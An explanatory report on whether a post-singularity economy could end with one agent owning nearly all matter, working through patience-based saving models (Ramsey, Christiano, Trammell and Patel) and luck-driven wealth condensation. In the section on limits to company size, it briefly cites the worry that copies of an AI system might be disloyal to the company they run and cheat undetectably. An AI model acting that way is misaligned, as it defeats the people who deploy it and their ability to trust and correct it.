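# Could a post-singularity economy end with a single profit-maximising agent controlling nearly all matter?

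## What the scenario says and what its terms mean

In a post-singularity economy, artificial intelligence (AI) does all the work, including research, management and investment, better and more cheaply than people. The singularity is a hypothetical moment when continued improvement in AI sets off an "intelligence explosion" and machines overtake human minds. No such economy exists. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the economist Wim Naudé classes the singularity as science fiction but thinks economists should study it.

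One conjecture is that a post-singularity economy would end with a single agent controlling nearly all matter. An agent here is anything that pursues goals and makes decisions, such as a person, a company, a state or an AI system. It gains control by saving the longest. All owners invest at first, but one after another they start spending, and the last to do so ends up with almost everything, which it then uses for its own purposes.

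### The scenario in six steps

1. AI does all the work. Human labour no longer earns much, and income goes to whoever owns capital.
2. Every owner invests through AI. Each hands its wealth to an AI system and has the system earn the highest return it can.
3. Owners stop investing at different dates. Some want things they can have soon, some care little about the distant future, and some decide that they have enough.
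4. Those still investing gain share. Their holdings go on compounding while the holdings of the spenders stand still or shrink.
5. One investor remains. Every other owner has dropped out, and the last one takes whatever unclaimed matter it can reach.
6. The last investor spends. No rival can overtake it any more and little remains to acquire, so it turns its matter to what it wanted all along.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the start of this scenario in *Ascended Economy?*, where automation extends to labour, corporate governance and capital investment, leaving "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists". He argues that such an economy could continue without human customers. In his thought experiment, one company buys steel to make mining robots, and another buys mining robots to mine steel. The two could trade indefinitely, even if no human wanted either product.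 If he is right, accumulation could go on for a very long time without anyone consuming anything, which the middle steps of the scenario require.

### Goals, saving and spending

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a terminal goal. If someone takes a bus to visit a friend, the visit is the terminal goal and the bus ride is instrumental. Money is usually instrumental too. Naudé notes that a consumer who wants goods will pursue income as a subgoal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals will share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. The scenario relies on this claim, because in it owners who want quite different things all begin by investing.

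Investment means using resources to obtain more resources later, and consumption means using them directly for a terminal goal, so that they no longer produce anything. For example, an AI system invests an asteroid if it turns the material into solar collectors and uses their power to reach the next asteroid. It would be consuming the asteroid if it carved it into a monument because making monuments was one of its terminal goals.

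Wealth in this scenario includes physical assets as well as money. L Rudolf L added a note to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* because many readers took "capital" to mean only money, when he also meant physical capital such as factories and data centres. By the end of the scenario, the important assets are matter and energy themselves.

The rate of return is the yearly growth of invested wealth. A savings account that turns $100 into $105 over a year has a rate of return of 5 per cent. The figure depends on the units used to measure wealth, as the economist Phil Trammell pointed out in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If every robot can turn into 100 robots by next year, he said, the interest rate measured in robots is about 10,000 per cent. But the number of ballerinas has not changed, so an owner who wants to watch ballet gains far less by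 waiting. The scenario measures wealth in matter, and its enormous returns are like the return in robots. Only an agent whose terminal goal can use matter in bulk would gain that much by waiting.

The discount rate measures how much less an agent values consumption for each year it is delayed, so a patient agent is one with a low discount rate. *Moral Interlude from The Wizard and the Prophet*, whose text comes from a book by the journalist Charles C. Mann, likens it to "the antimatter version of an interest rate", since interest makes a sum grow over time, while discounting reduces a future sum to a smaller value today. Suppose a house is worth $200,000 to a buyer who can move in now. If the buyer has to wait ten years, the promise of the house is worth about $123,000 today at a discount rate of 5 per cent, or about $181,000 at 1 per cent.

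If twice the consumption is always twice as good for an agent, then as a rough rule it does best to keep investing while its rate of return exceeds its discount rate, and to start consuming once the return falls below it. An agent's switching date is when it stops investing and starts consuming. For a worker with a pension fund, that is roughly the day of retirement.

A singleton is a single decision-maker at the highest level, with no rival able to threaten it. A government that holds all the armed force inside its borders comes close on a small scale, though other states can still threaten it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Naudé uses it more narrowly, for one superintelligent AI dominating the planet. Its opposite is a multipolar scenario, which *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines as a situation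 where no single agent takes over the world. The scenario in this report starts multipolar and is supposed to end with a singleton. But an agent that owned 99 per cent of all matter would be a singleton only if the holders of the other 1 per cent could not do it serious harm.

### Two kinds of wealth maximiser

The phrase "wealth maximiser" can describe two kinds of agent, and the scenario ends differently depending on which one is meant. Some agents might want wealth for its own sake, as a miser does. Others might want as much wealth as possible in order to spend it later. Both can behave identically while they accumulate, saving everything, seeking the highest return and buying out whoever is selling. The miser would then go on owning and guarding nearly everything, because spending any of its matter would leave it with less of the one thing it wants. The other agent would at some point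 use its holdings for the purpose it had been saving for.

Both motives came up in Patel's interview with Trammell and a second economist, Alex Imas. Patel pointed to Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its earnings and spend the money on himself but prefers to let the company build more data centres. Imas conceded that a few agents with a pure taste for accumulation could come to dominate the economy, as Patel predicted. But he doubted that the taste is common, since rich industrialists have historically used their capital to buy things or build libraries. Trammell called it "a weird preference" but "not a hypothetical preference", because some people have always had it. He said their fortunes dissolved because heirs squandered the money or foundations spent it.

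Trammell also listed instrumental reasons to accumulate wealth. People who want to influence politics, philosophy or religion can end up in an arms race with those pushing the other way. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, might save for a very long time in order to create vast numbers of happy beings later. We can't tell from Zuckerberg's shares which motive he has, since a person who never sells might be a miser or might be saving for something, and Trammell himself doubted that anyone knows what the very rich are thinking. Patel thought it made no difference what a greedy agent is greedy for. That is fair as a claim about who ends up owning things, but motive does matter for the last step of the scenario, which only an agent that wants wealth for later spending would take.

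### Three readings of the ending

"One agent ends up with everything" can mean that the last investor owns most of the wealth still invested. This is nearly true by definition, because once everyone else has stopped investing, the remaining investor owns all the invested wealth, even if many of those who stopped are richer.

It can also mean that the last investor owns most matter, including matter that others already use. This is a far stronger claim, as an example shows. Suppose that ten owners start with equal holdings of matter, that every invested holding doubles each year, and that one owner stops investing at the end of each year and keeps what it has. When the ninth stops, the tenth owns all the wealth still invested but only a third of the matter that the ten hold, because the ninth has exactly as much and the other eight together have almost as much again. Eight more doublings would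 raise the tenth's share above 99 per cent, but they would require new matter amounting to some 85 times what all ten held when the ninth stopped. The frontier is matter that can be reached but that nobody yet owns or uses. Whether the last investor comes to own nearly all matter depends heavily on how much frontier remains when its rivals stop investing.

The remaining possibility is one company that owns everything on behalf of many shareholders. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches this ending from the assumption that everybody with money gets the same powerful AI at the same moment and tells it to earn the highest possible return. Some agents pull ahead early. They reinvest in the next-best market, buy or merge with whoever occupies it, and never grow too big to manage, because an AI with more to manage can copy itself. In the end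 there may be only one company, in which some people own enormous stakes and others almost nothing.

A merger pools ownership, so the resulting company has one management but many owners, who may want incompatible things. It therefore has no single terminal goal to use all that matter for. A comment under the post suggests that large shareholders could use their influence over the law, monopoly prices or force until the small ones had lost everything. Unless that happens, the single company is far from the six-step scenario, which requires an agent that owns nearly all matter on its own account.

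### Where the idea comes from, and its rivals

The scenario does not appear to have a founding text. Its account of who wins comes from the economics of saving. The Ramsey conjecture, named after the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey, is that the most patient households own all capital in the long run. Trammell applied similar reasoning to an AI economy when he told Patel that a person who always wants more capital will save at a higher rate and so hold most of the wealth in the long run. The terms "terminal goal" and "singleton" come from the theory of AI risk.

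Online discussions have each combined some of these pieces. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* remarked that a person who had been given the Earth might not much mind missing out on the Moon, but that over time more will go to whoever is still multiplying, or to whoever owns a lot and spends little. This describes the middle of the scenario. Scott Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) takes the competition further. Its agents compete for shares of a currency, perhaps one based on mass-energy, and any agent that on principle collects less than it could dies out within the first million years. But many competitors survive in Alexander's version, and none can ever stop competing and spend what it has. The LessWrong post does end with a single company, but that company wins through luck and scale, and it still has shareholders.

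Rival accounts dispute nearly every step in the scenario. One holds that patience matters little, because early luck and the advantages of size would determine the winner long before differences in saving could. Another, which Alexander summarises in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, is that equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same rate of return, so shares of wealth would stay roughly where they were before the singularity. Some expect the surviving owners to merge by agreement into one agent that serves a mixture of their goals. Others doubt that legal title would protect its holders for long enough to matter. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) raises a similar worry, citing the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who owned a great deal but missed most of the growth.

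## The case that the most patient investor ends up with everything

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2014) argues in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* that extremely patient owners will eventually hold the great majority of the world's resources. Most of next year's resources come from using this year's, and by default whoever controls the old ones also controls the new ones. Owners who spend part of what they have therefore lose share each year to owners who invest everything.

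Christiano calls this model naive and, as an account of the world so far, "empirically untenable", but he thinks there is a good chance that AI will make it true. Economists have been proving similar results about households that save since 1980, and their proofs show more clearly which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

### Christiano's model

Christiano asks which values control resources, rather than which people do. He pictures people and organisations as "soups of potentially conflicting values". For him, a value controls a resource when someone is using the resource to serve it, and values include self-interest as well as moral ideals. If a woman puts half her fortune into a fund for future generations and spends the other half on yachts, her money serves two values, one patient and one impatient, which compete even though one person owns all of it.

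If all owners invested all their resources, the total would grow but their shares would stay the same, so an owner with 1 per cent would expect to keep 1 per cent. Shares change when some owners spend more than others. Suppose that two owners have 50 tonnes of machinery each and that machinery yields 10 per cent a year. One reinvests its whole yield and the other consumes it. After 25 years the first has about 542 tonnes, or 92 per cent of the total. After 50 years it has more than 99 per cent, even though the second still has its original 50 tonnes.

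Once extremely patient values hold almost everything, the shares in Christiano's model stop changing again, perhaps until some of the holders stop being patient. The model therefore ends with a group of patient owners, and nothing in it reduces the group to one. A single owner would emerge only if small differences in patience among them also mattered, as they do in the economics of saving.

### Why history has gone differently

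If the model described today's world, long-term investors would dominate the economy and savings rates would be close to 100 per cent. Christiano attributes most of the mismatch to the fact that people are the world's most important resource, and controlling a large part of the world today doesn't bring control over the people who will live in it tomorrow.

He gives four examples. Each generation only loosely shapes what the next one wants, so values that 1 per cent of people hold now may become far more or less common. An owner of 1 per cent of all capital receives only about 0.3 per cent of world output, because most output goes to workers as wages. Governments would probably tax or confiscate much of that. Owners also die, and the managers who succeed them never share their values exactly, so a fortune drifts from its original purpose with each succession.

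AI could change this. Christiano imagines that cheap machine intelligence has pushed human wages below subsistence. Value then lies in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which an owner can control in a way that nobody controls people. An owner can probably, in the end, choose the values of the AI systems it builds, so if 1 per cent of existing systems serve its purposes, 1 per cent of new ones will too. An owner with 1 per cent of the machines that do the labour also receives 1 per cent of the income from labour. It can replace a manager with a successor designed to have exactly the same values, or keep running copies of the old one.

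Christiano's answer on taxation is the least convincing. He expects that AI systems might win political representation if they can argue as well as people and appear as sympathetic. If 1 per cent of them shared an owner's values, that owner would have no particular reason to fear redistribution. But this works only if owners can gain votes by building more machines, so that votes follow wealth. A government that foresaw this could deny the machines the vote.

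He also considers losses that no owner can prevent. If accidents destroy 1 per cent of everything each year in a world that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent, growth is 1 per cent and the owners' shares stay the same. If one owner's loss is someone else's windfall, owners can build machines to look for windfalls, and an owner with a tenth of the resources will have about a tenth of these machines. These arguments address average losses, but an unlucky owner could still fall behind an equally patient one. Christiano finds the whole argument "plausible though very far from certain".

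### Ramsey's conjecture and its proofs

The economic version of the argument began in the last pages of Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Ramsey imagined families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates. At the upper limit of spending, which he called bliss, a family has all the satisfaction it could conceivably get. At the lower limit, it has just enough to survive.

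A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate gains by waiting, so it saves, and its spending rises over time. A family with a discount rate above the interest rate prefers to spend now, so it uses up its capital, then borrows for as long as anyone will lend, and its spending falls. The economy settles only when every family's spending has stopped changing, and by then each family must have reached one of the two limits. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

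In Ramsey's version, many families can belong to the thrifty class because each stops wanting more when it reaches bliss. Later economists dropped this upper limit. Without it, a family keeps saving as long as its discount rate is below the interest rate, so the economy can't reach a steady state until the interest rate has fallen to the lowest discount rate of any family. At that rate, every other family would rather spend than save, and only the most patient family still holds capital.

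Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved this for an economy that is already in an unchanging state. He added a rule that no household may borrow, and showed that only one such state is then possible, in which the most patient household owns all the wealth and every other household consumes exactly its wages. The proof doesn't establish whether an economy that starts in a different state will ever reach this one.

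Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, filled this gap for an economy in which time runs continuously, as it did in Ramsey's paper. They assumed that:

- a fixed number of households live for ever and correctly foresee all future wages and interest rates;
- the economy produces a single good, which households can either consume or turn into capital;
- every household supplies the same constant amount of labour and earns a wage for it;
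- each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before, because the amount of labour is fixed;
- nobody is large enough to influence prices;
- one household is strictly more patient than all the others;
- no household may borrow.

Under these conditions, the most patient household owns the entire capital stock from some date onward, whatever the starting distribution. This holds even if it starts with no capital, because it can save out of its wages. Capital, wages and interest then settle towards Becker's resting point, where the return after depreciation equals that household's discount rate. At that point the household has no reason to add to its capital, so it consumes all the income from it.

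The ban on borrowing protects impatient households, which lose their capital but keep their wages. Without the ban, they could also borrow against their future wages. Mitra and Sorger cite a 1982 result by the economist Truman Bewley for an economy with unrestricted borrowing, in which all but the most patient households consume nothing after a finite time.

The assumption that nobody can influence prices becomes implausible once one household owns all the capital in an economy, because that household would almost certainly notice that its own saving moved the interest rate. The conjecture also has exceptions, for instance when time is divided into separate periods. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* shows another exception, which arises when new households keep arriving.

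### What changes when wages vanish

Ramsey's most patient investor, who ends up owning all the capital, would receive nearly all income in a post-singularity economy, because people would earn almost no wages. The same investor would be less dominant in an economy that still relied on human workers. Capital's share of national income in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent (Trammell and Patel, 2025, *Capital in the 22nd Century*), and the rest would still go to workers.

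If wages disappeared, there would also no longer be a date by which the most patient owner holds all the capital. An impatient household in Mitra and Sorger's economy can let its capital run out because it knows it will still earn wages. Without them, it would have nothing to consume once its capital was gone. The model's households would never let that happen, because the less they consume, the more they value a little extra consumption, without limit. They would instead live off a shrinking remainder, and the most patient owner's share would approach 100 per cent but never reach it.

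The ban on borrowing matters less without wages, because people with no future wages to pledge can borrow only against property they already own.

In Mitra and Sorger's economy, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, because there are only so many workers to use the machines. If machines did all the work, each new machine would also be a new worker, and the return could stay high as long as there were materials and energy to build more. Moderately impatient owners might then keep getting richer for a very long time while their share of total wealth shrank.

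### How fast the patient owner gains

The speed of the process depends on how an owner values additional consumption. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, so going from one house to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. An owner with logarithmic utility that lives entirely off capital consumes a fixed fraction of its wealth each year, equal to its discount rate.

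Let W be the owner's wealth today, c(t) its consumption per year at time t, ρ its discount rate and r the rate of return, with all rates compounding continuously.

1. With logarithmic utility, one extra unit of consumption at time t is worth 1/c(t) at that time, and discounting reduces this to e^(−ρt)/c(t) today.
2. A unit invested today becomes e^(rt) units by time t. Under the best plan the owner can't gain by shifting a unit from one date to another, so 1/c(0) = e^(rt) × e^(−ρt)/c(t). This means that c(t) = c(0) × e^((r−ρ)t), so consumption grows at the rate r − ρ.
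3. To pay for consumption at time t, the owner has to set aside c(t) × e^(−rt) today. This equals c(0) × e^(−ρt), and the rate of return has cancelled out.
4. Adding up these amounts over all future dates gives c(0)/ρ. They must use up exactly the owner's wealth, so c(0) = ρW.

The return cancels out in the same way if it changes over time. Ramsey had found a related pattern in a special case, where a community does best to save a constant proportion of its income from capital.

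An owner's wealth therefore grows at the rate of return minus the owner's discount rate. If two owners earn the same return, the ratio of their fortunes grows at the difference between their discount rates, whatever the return is. Suppose one owner has 1 per cent of all wealth and a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, while everyone else has the other 99 per cent and a discount rate of 2 per cent. The ratio of the first owner's wealth to everyone else's then grows by 1.9 per cent a year. It has to increase 99-fold before the two sides are equal, which takes ln(99)/0.019, or about 242 years. After about another 242 years, the first owner has 99 per cent of all wealth.

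| Years | Patient owner's share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 200 | 31% |
| 242 | 50% |
| 300 | 75% |
| 400 | 95% |
| 484 | 99% |

Even a small difference in patience eventually produces a single winner, but this can take a very long time. If the others discounted at 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the patient owner would need about 4,600 years to reach half. The time this takes depends on the gap between the most patient owner and the next most patient, which might be tiny among AI systems built to similar designs.

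Faster growth in total wealth doesn't make the patient owner's share rise any sooner. If total wealth doubled every year for 50 years, it would reach about a million billion times its starting level, but the patient owner's share in the example would rise only from 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. A very fast expansion could therefore use up the frontier before differences in patience had changed the owners' shares much.

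The formula also works when the return is zero, as it would be if all matter already had an owner and yielded no more matter. After 242 years the patient owner in the example would again have half of all remaining matter, but it would have less than it started with. The others would have consumed nearly all of theirs, so less than 2 per cent of the original stock would be left.

### When investors drop out

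Owners with logarithmic utility both invest and consume from the first day, so they never switch from one to the other. The scenario, in which owners save everything and later switch to consuming, fits linear utility better, where twice the consumption is always twice as good. For example, an agent has linear utility if it wants as many monuments as possible and values the millionth as highly as the first.

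Such an agent should either invest all its matter or consume all of it, because it values each additional monument as much as the last. Suppose its discount rate is 2 per cent. If the return on investment is 5 per cent, a tonne of matter invested for another year becomes 1.05 tonnes, which are worth about 1.03 tonnes of consumption today, so the agent should keep everything invested. If the return is 1 per cent, the tonne becomes 1.01 tonnes, worth only about 0.99 today, and the agent should consume everything at once. It therefore switches from investing to consuming when the return falls below its discount rate.

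This reasoning assumes that a falling return won't recover. An agent that expected a dip to be short might do better to keep its investments. If the return stayed above an agent's discount rate for ever, the agent would never consume, because waiting would always look better. The scenario therefore depends on the return eventually falling, as it probably would once unclaimed matter became scarce and distant.

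As the return on investment falls, the least patient investors stop investing first. Suppose four owners with linear utility start with equal holdings and earn the same return, which begins at 20 per cent and halves every century. Each owner invests everything until the return falls to that owner's discount rate. Matter that an owner has put to its final use still counts as that owner's.

| Discount rate | Switching date | Share of all matter held when the last owner switches |
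|---|---|---|
| 10% | year 100 | less than 0.001% |
| 5% | year 200 | 0.08% |
| 2% | year 332 | 6% |
| 0.1% | year 764 | 94% |

The four owners are equally rich until year 100, when the least patient stops investing. From year 332 only one owner is still investing. The return has fallen to 2 per cent by then and keeps falling, but that owner compounds its returns for more than four centuries, and its holding grows more than 15-fold.

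For this to happen, the four owners together would have to end up with nearly 800 billion times the matter they started with. If the frontier ran out in year 332, the last two owners would have almost equal holdings, so there would be no single winner.

### Trammell and Patel's version

*Capital in the 22nd Century* applies the economics of saving to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument, in a 2013 book, that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster.

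Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. So when the rich accumulated capital, they pushed interest rates down and wages up, which limited the effect on incomes. They support this with a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

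Trammell and Patel's explanation of history differs from Christiano's and leaves more unexplained. Mitra and Sorger's economy also has scarce labour and rising wages, yet one household still ends up with all the capital. Scarce labour limits capital's income but doesn't stop its ownership from concentrating. Explaining why no family has come to own everything also requires death, wayward heirs and taxes, which Christiano lists. Trammell and Patel do say that spending sprees have repeatedly shrunk family fortunes.

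Their main premise is full automation, in which every good and service can be automated, or has a close substitute that can, and capital is abundant. They also assume that owners keep their property, which critics dispute. Under these assumptions, robots stay useful as they multiply, and their owners' share of income approaches 100 per cent. If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at a high level. They suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

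They expect it to go higher still, because the rich will probably continue to save more and earn more, while others will lose their usual ways of catching up. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, and young people build up savings from their wages. Neither works when labour earns little, so a family that spent its fortune could never recover it.

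According to Trammell and Patel, the earth would go to people who start out richest, are most patient, invest for the fastest long-run growth and can best commit themselves and their heirs to keep investing this way. Commitment matters because an heir could defeat the founder's purpose by spending in ten years a fortune that had grown for 300. Family trusts can already restrict what heirs spend, and AI systems may be easier to bind to a policy than people are. US law requires charitable foundations to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but this rule would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher than today's, as Trammell and Patel expect.

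In the essay, "approximately everything" goes to the people who are richest at the transition, or their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save most and invest for long-run returns. In Patel's own summary, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control "all the galaxies". Under the share formula, this class would eventually narrow to its most patient member if the return stayed equal for all and nothing interrupted the process. That would require growth to last long enough, and the essay doesn't predict how long growth would last.

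Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a global tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth. They accept that it would slow growth, since growth in an automated economy depends directly on saving, but they see almost no other way to limit inequality. One reason the rate has to rise with wealth is that, under the share formula, a yearly tax of 1 per cent on every fortune lowers all growth rates equally and leaves the gap between patient and impatient owners' rates unchanged. In the example with the 242-year wait, an extra tax of 1.9 per cent a year on the patient owner's wealth alone would hold its share steady.

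They also propose heavy taxes on large inheritances, with subsidies for small ones. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will consume themselves, so such a tax should discourage saving less than a tax on the living. It would do little about an AI system or a trust that never dies, but a minimum spending rate would reach those owners. If everyone in the example had to spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year, the patient owner would lose its advantage, unless it found a way to pass off investment as spending. The essay notes that some people might try this by spending on research, for instance.

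All of these measures need international agreement, because owners can move their investments to wherever taxes are low. The essay gives the example of an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor then puts all new investment into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised its tax after about a decade at a return of 5 per cent, or within a year at 100 per cent. The country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and sanctions against it would then be hard to enforce. Owners might also put their capital in international waters or outer space, where no country has jurisdiction.

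Land and other natural resources are easier to tax because their owners can't move them. Trammell and Patel don't think taxing them would be enough, since natural resources currently bring in at most about 5 per cent of income and a tax can't take more than that. They presume that this share would rise to 100 per cent as solar panels and robot factories filled the world. A tax on matter would therefore raise the most near the end of the scenario, after the most patient owners had gained most of their lead.

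## The case that luck, risk and scale produce one owner

The argument from patience assumes that every owner earns the same return. If returns differ, one owner could end up with nearly everything even if all are equally patient. An owner might earn more than its rivals because it was lucky, was already larger, or took risks that they avoided.

### An early lead

The LessWrong post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* combines luck with size. When everyone gets the same AI at the same moment, there are thousands of good ideas to invest in, with widely varying returns. Nobody can tell beforehand which will do best, because even a superintelligent AI probably can't predict research results precisely while all its competitors are also advancing quickly. Some owners' agents happen to choose better ideas in the first few minutes, and the post attributes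 the eventual inequality to those early choices.

The early leaders then become hard to catch. The post gives the example of advanced chip factories, which require enormous capital, years of accumulated know-how and scarce supplies. Their owners know exactly how much they can charge before it becomes worthwhile for someone else to build a factory. Only someone with another very profitable business could afford to enter the market, and they might merge with the incumbent instead.

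Owning a scarce material would give less protection. If one company cornered the copper market, its competitors' AI might find new deposits. According to the post, a larger advantage would come from having powerful AI before everyone else, as the companies that build it will.

However, a head start isn't enough to produce a single owner. Suppose one owner has ten times as much as its nearest rival after the early scramble. If both then earn 20 per cent a year, it will still have ten times as much a thousand years later. If the larger owner earns 21 per cent while the rival earns 20, it will have 99 times as much after about 276 years. Buying the rival at a fair price doesn't change this, because the buyer gives up as much as it gets. So the post's ending requires large owners to keep earning higher returns than small ones, however large they become.

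### Limits to the size of a company

Economists have asked since the 1930s why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Something must therefore be holding firms back. Austin Robinson and Ronald Coase suggested that larger firms are harder to coordinate. Later economists added that employees have their own interests and that managers can't know everything their staff know.

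Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that these obstacles seem to come from human nature. People pass on what they know slowly and incompletely, and most dislike work, so someone has to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to design them not to shirk. This fits the post's claim that an AI-run company can keep growing by copying its agents.

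Size could also reduce costs. As AI agents work, they generate data that can improve them, and a company can copy each improvement to all its agents. A company that produced more would then learn faster. Its agents might also apply what they had learned in one industry to another. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms, each active in many industries. This supports the post's prediction of conglomerates, but it doesn't show that a single firm would end up owning everything.

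AI would make a huge firm easier to run, but the post omits that AI would also make it easier to find suppliers, compare prices and negotiate contracts. On Coase's account, a firm makes a part itself if that costs less than buying it from someone else. If the costs of running a firm and of dealing with suppliers fell equally, firms would have no particular reason to grow.

Competitors may be able to earn monopoly profits without merging. Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being programmed to, in laboratory experiments and apparently at German petrol stations.

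Copying agents solves the problem of limited attention, but it creates others. Developers can't yet be sure what goals their AI systems are pursuing, so a million copies of one system might be disloyal to the company they run, as human employees can be. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might cheat in ways that people can't detect. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Automated trading probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. A conglomerate run by copies of one system could suffer a loss on that scale throughout its business, while a smaller rival using a different system avoided it.

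Distance would eventually matter too. Agents in one data centre can share information almost instantly, but a message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so a company spread over many stars would have to let its branches make most decisions alone. It is doubtful that such a company would still be one agent. The case for very large AI companies on Earth is fairly strong, but neither the post nor the economics of firms gives a reason to expect only one.

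### How chance alone concentrates wealth

One owner can also pull ahead without any advantage of size. In wealth condensation, nearly all wealth ends up with one holder through chance alone. The yard-sale model is the simplest illustration. Two people chosen at random trade, and a fair coin decides which of them gains slightly at the other's expense. The stake is a fraction of the poorer person's wealth, so neither can lose more than they own. Then another random pair trades, and so on forever.

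In the yard-sale model, one person ends up with everything even though the trades favour nobody. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof of this result, which others had already proved, and extends it to a version in which the trades favour the richer person.

Fair trades have this effect because gains and losses compound as percentages. Suppose the stake is 20 per cent of the poorer trader's wealth. If that trader wins once and loses once, it has 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it started with. The richer trader stakes the same amount, but this is a smaller share of its wealth, so it loses a smaller share to ups and downs. Poor traders therefore tend to get poorer, although a few have winning streaks that offset the others' losses.

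In the fair version, the chance that a trader ends up with everything equals its share at the start. Its expected share never changes, because the coin is fair. Since the only possible final shares are nothing and everything, a trader that starts with 30 per cent of all wealth must have a 30 per cent chance of getting the rest. Always staking less than the others doesn't change that chance.

Total wealth in the yard-sale model is fixed, but growth doesn't prevent condensation. In *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz and Fernholz (2014) studied households that live for ever, are equally patient and have equally good investments. Each household has its own risky investment, such as a family business, and can't share the risk. They proved that the richest household's share of all wealth, averaged over time, approaches 100 per cent.

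An example with two investors shows how this happens. Suppose they start with equal wealth and have the same expected return, but their returns vary independently, with a volatility of 20 per cent a year. (Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, a measure of how widely they vary.)

1. Let D be the natural logarithm of the first investor's wealth divided by the second's. It starts at 0, because they are equally rich.
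2. Each investor's luck adds a random amount to D every year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Independent variations add up as squares, so after t years D has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(2t).
3. After 400 years, this is about 5.66.
4. One investor holds more than 99 per cent of the total if it has more than 99 times as much as the other, which means that D is above ln(99) or below −ln(99), or about 4.6 in either direction.
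5. If D follows a normal distribution, the chance of this is about 42 per cent.

| Years | Chance that one of the two holds over 99% |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 400 | 42% |
| 1,600 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 87% |

Wealth becomes concentrated more slowly when there are more investors. Fernholz and Fernholz simulated a million households that started out equally rich. When each household's wealth had a volatility of 10 per cent, the richest 1 per cent owned a third of all wealth within 300 years, about the same share as in the United States in 2001, and nearly 80 per cent after 1,000 years. When volatility was 20 per cent, one household owned practically everything after a little over 1,000 years.

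That household lost its position because others had better luck, and within about 500 years the richest household in the simulation held less than 20 per cent of all wealth. Later, a single household held nearly everything for most of a period of about 3,000 years. Fernholz and Fernholz proved that every leader is eventually overtaken, although the periods of dominance can get longer and more extreme. Luck therefore tends to produce one dominant owner at a time rather than a permanent one.

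However, a rival with a billionth of the leader's wealth can catch up only if it keeps finding good investments, and it can't multiply its matter a billionfold once there is no unclaimed matter left. Whoever happened to be ahead at that point might stay ahead permanently.

### When luck matters more than patience

Differences due to luck grow with the square root of time, while differences due to patience grow in proportion to time, so luck matters more at first and patience later. How long the shift takes depends on how different the owners are.

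Suppose two owners have logarithmic utility, discount rates that differ by 1.9 percentage points (as in the patience example), and returns with independent volatilities of 20 per cent. The typical effect of luck is larger than the effect of patience for about the first 220 years. If their discount rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points, this period lasts about 80,000 years. So if AI systems built to similar designs were almost equally patient, luck would probably decide which of them was ahead when the frontier ran out.

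### What stops condensation

Fernholz and Fernholz assume that nothing makes rich households' wealth grow more slowly, in percentage terms, than poor households' wealth. Taxes and wages can both have this effect. In an extension of their model, people die and leave their wealth to a child, and each child also starts life with the same future earnings. These earnings add proportionally far more to a poor family's wealth than to a rich family's, which can keep inequality stable if parents don't leave too much. Without wages, wealth in the model again concentrates at the top. A post-singularity economy would therefore lose one of the forces that have limited the effect of luck until now.

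In *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz (2016) models inequality as depending on two quantities. It rises with the amount of risk that households can't share with each other, and falls with the strength of whatever pulls their wealth back towards the average.

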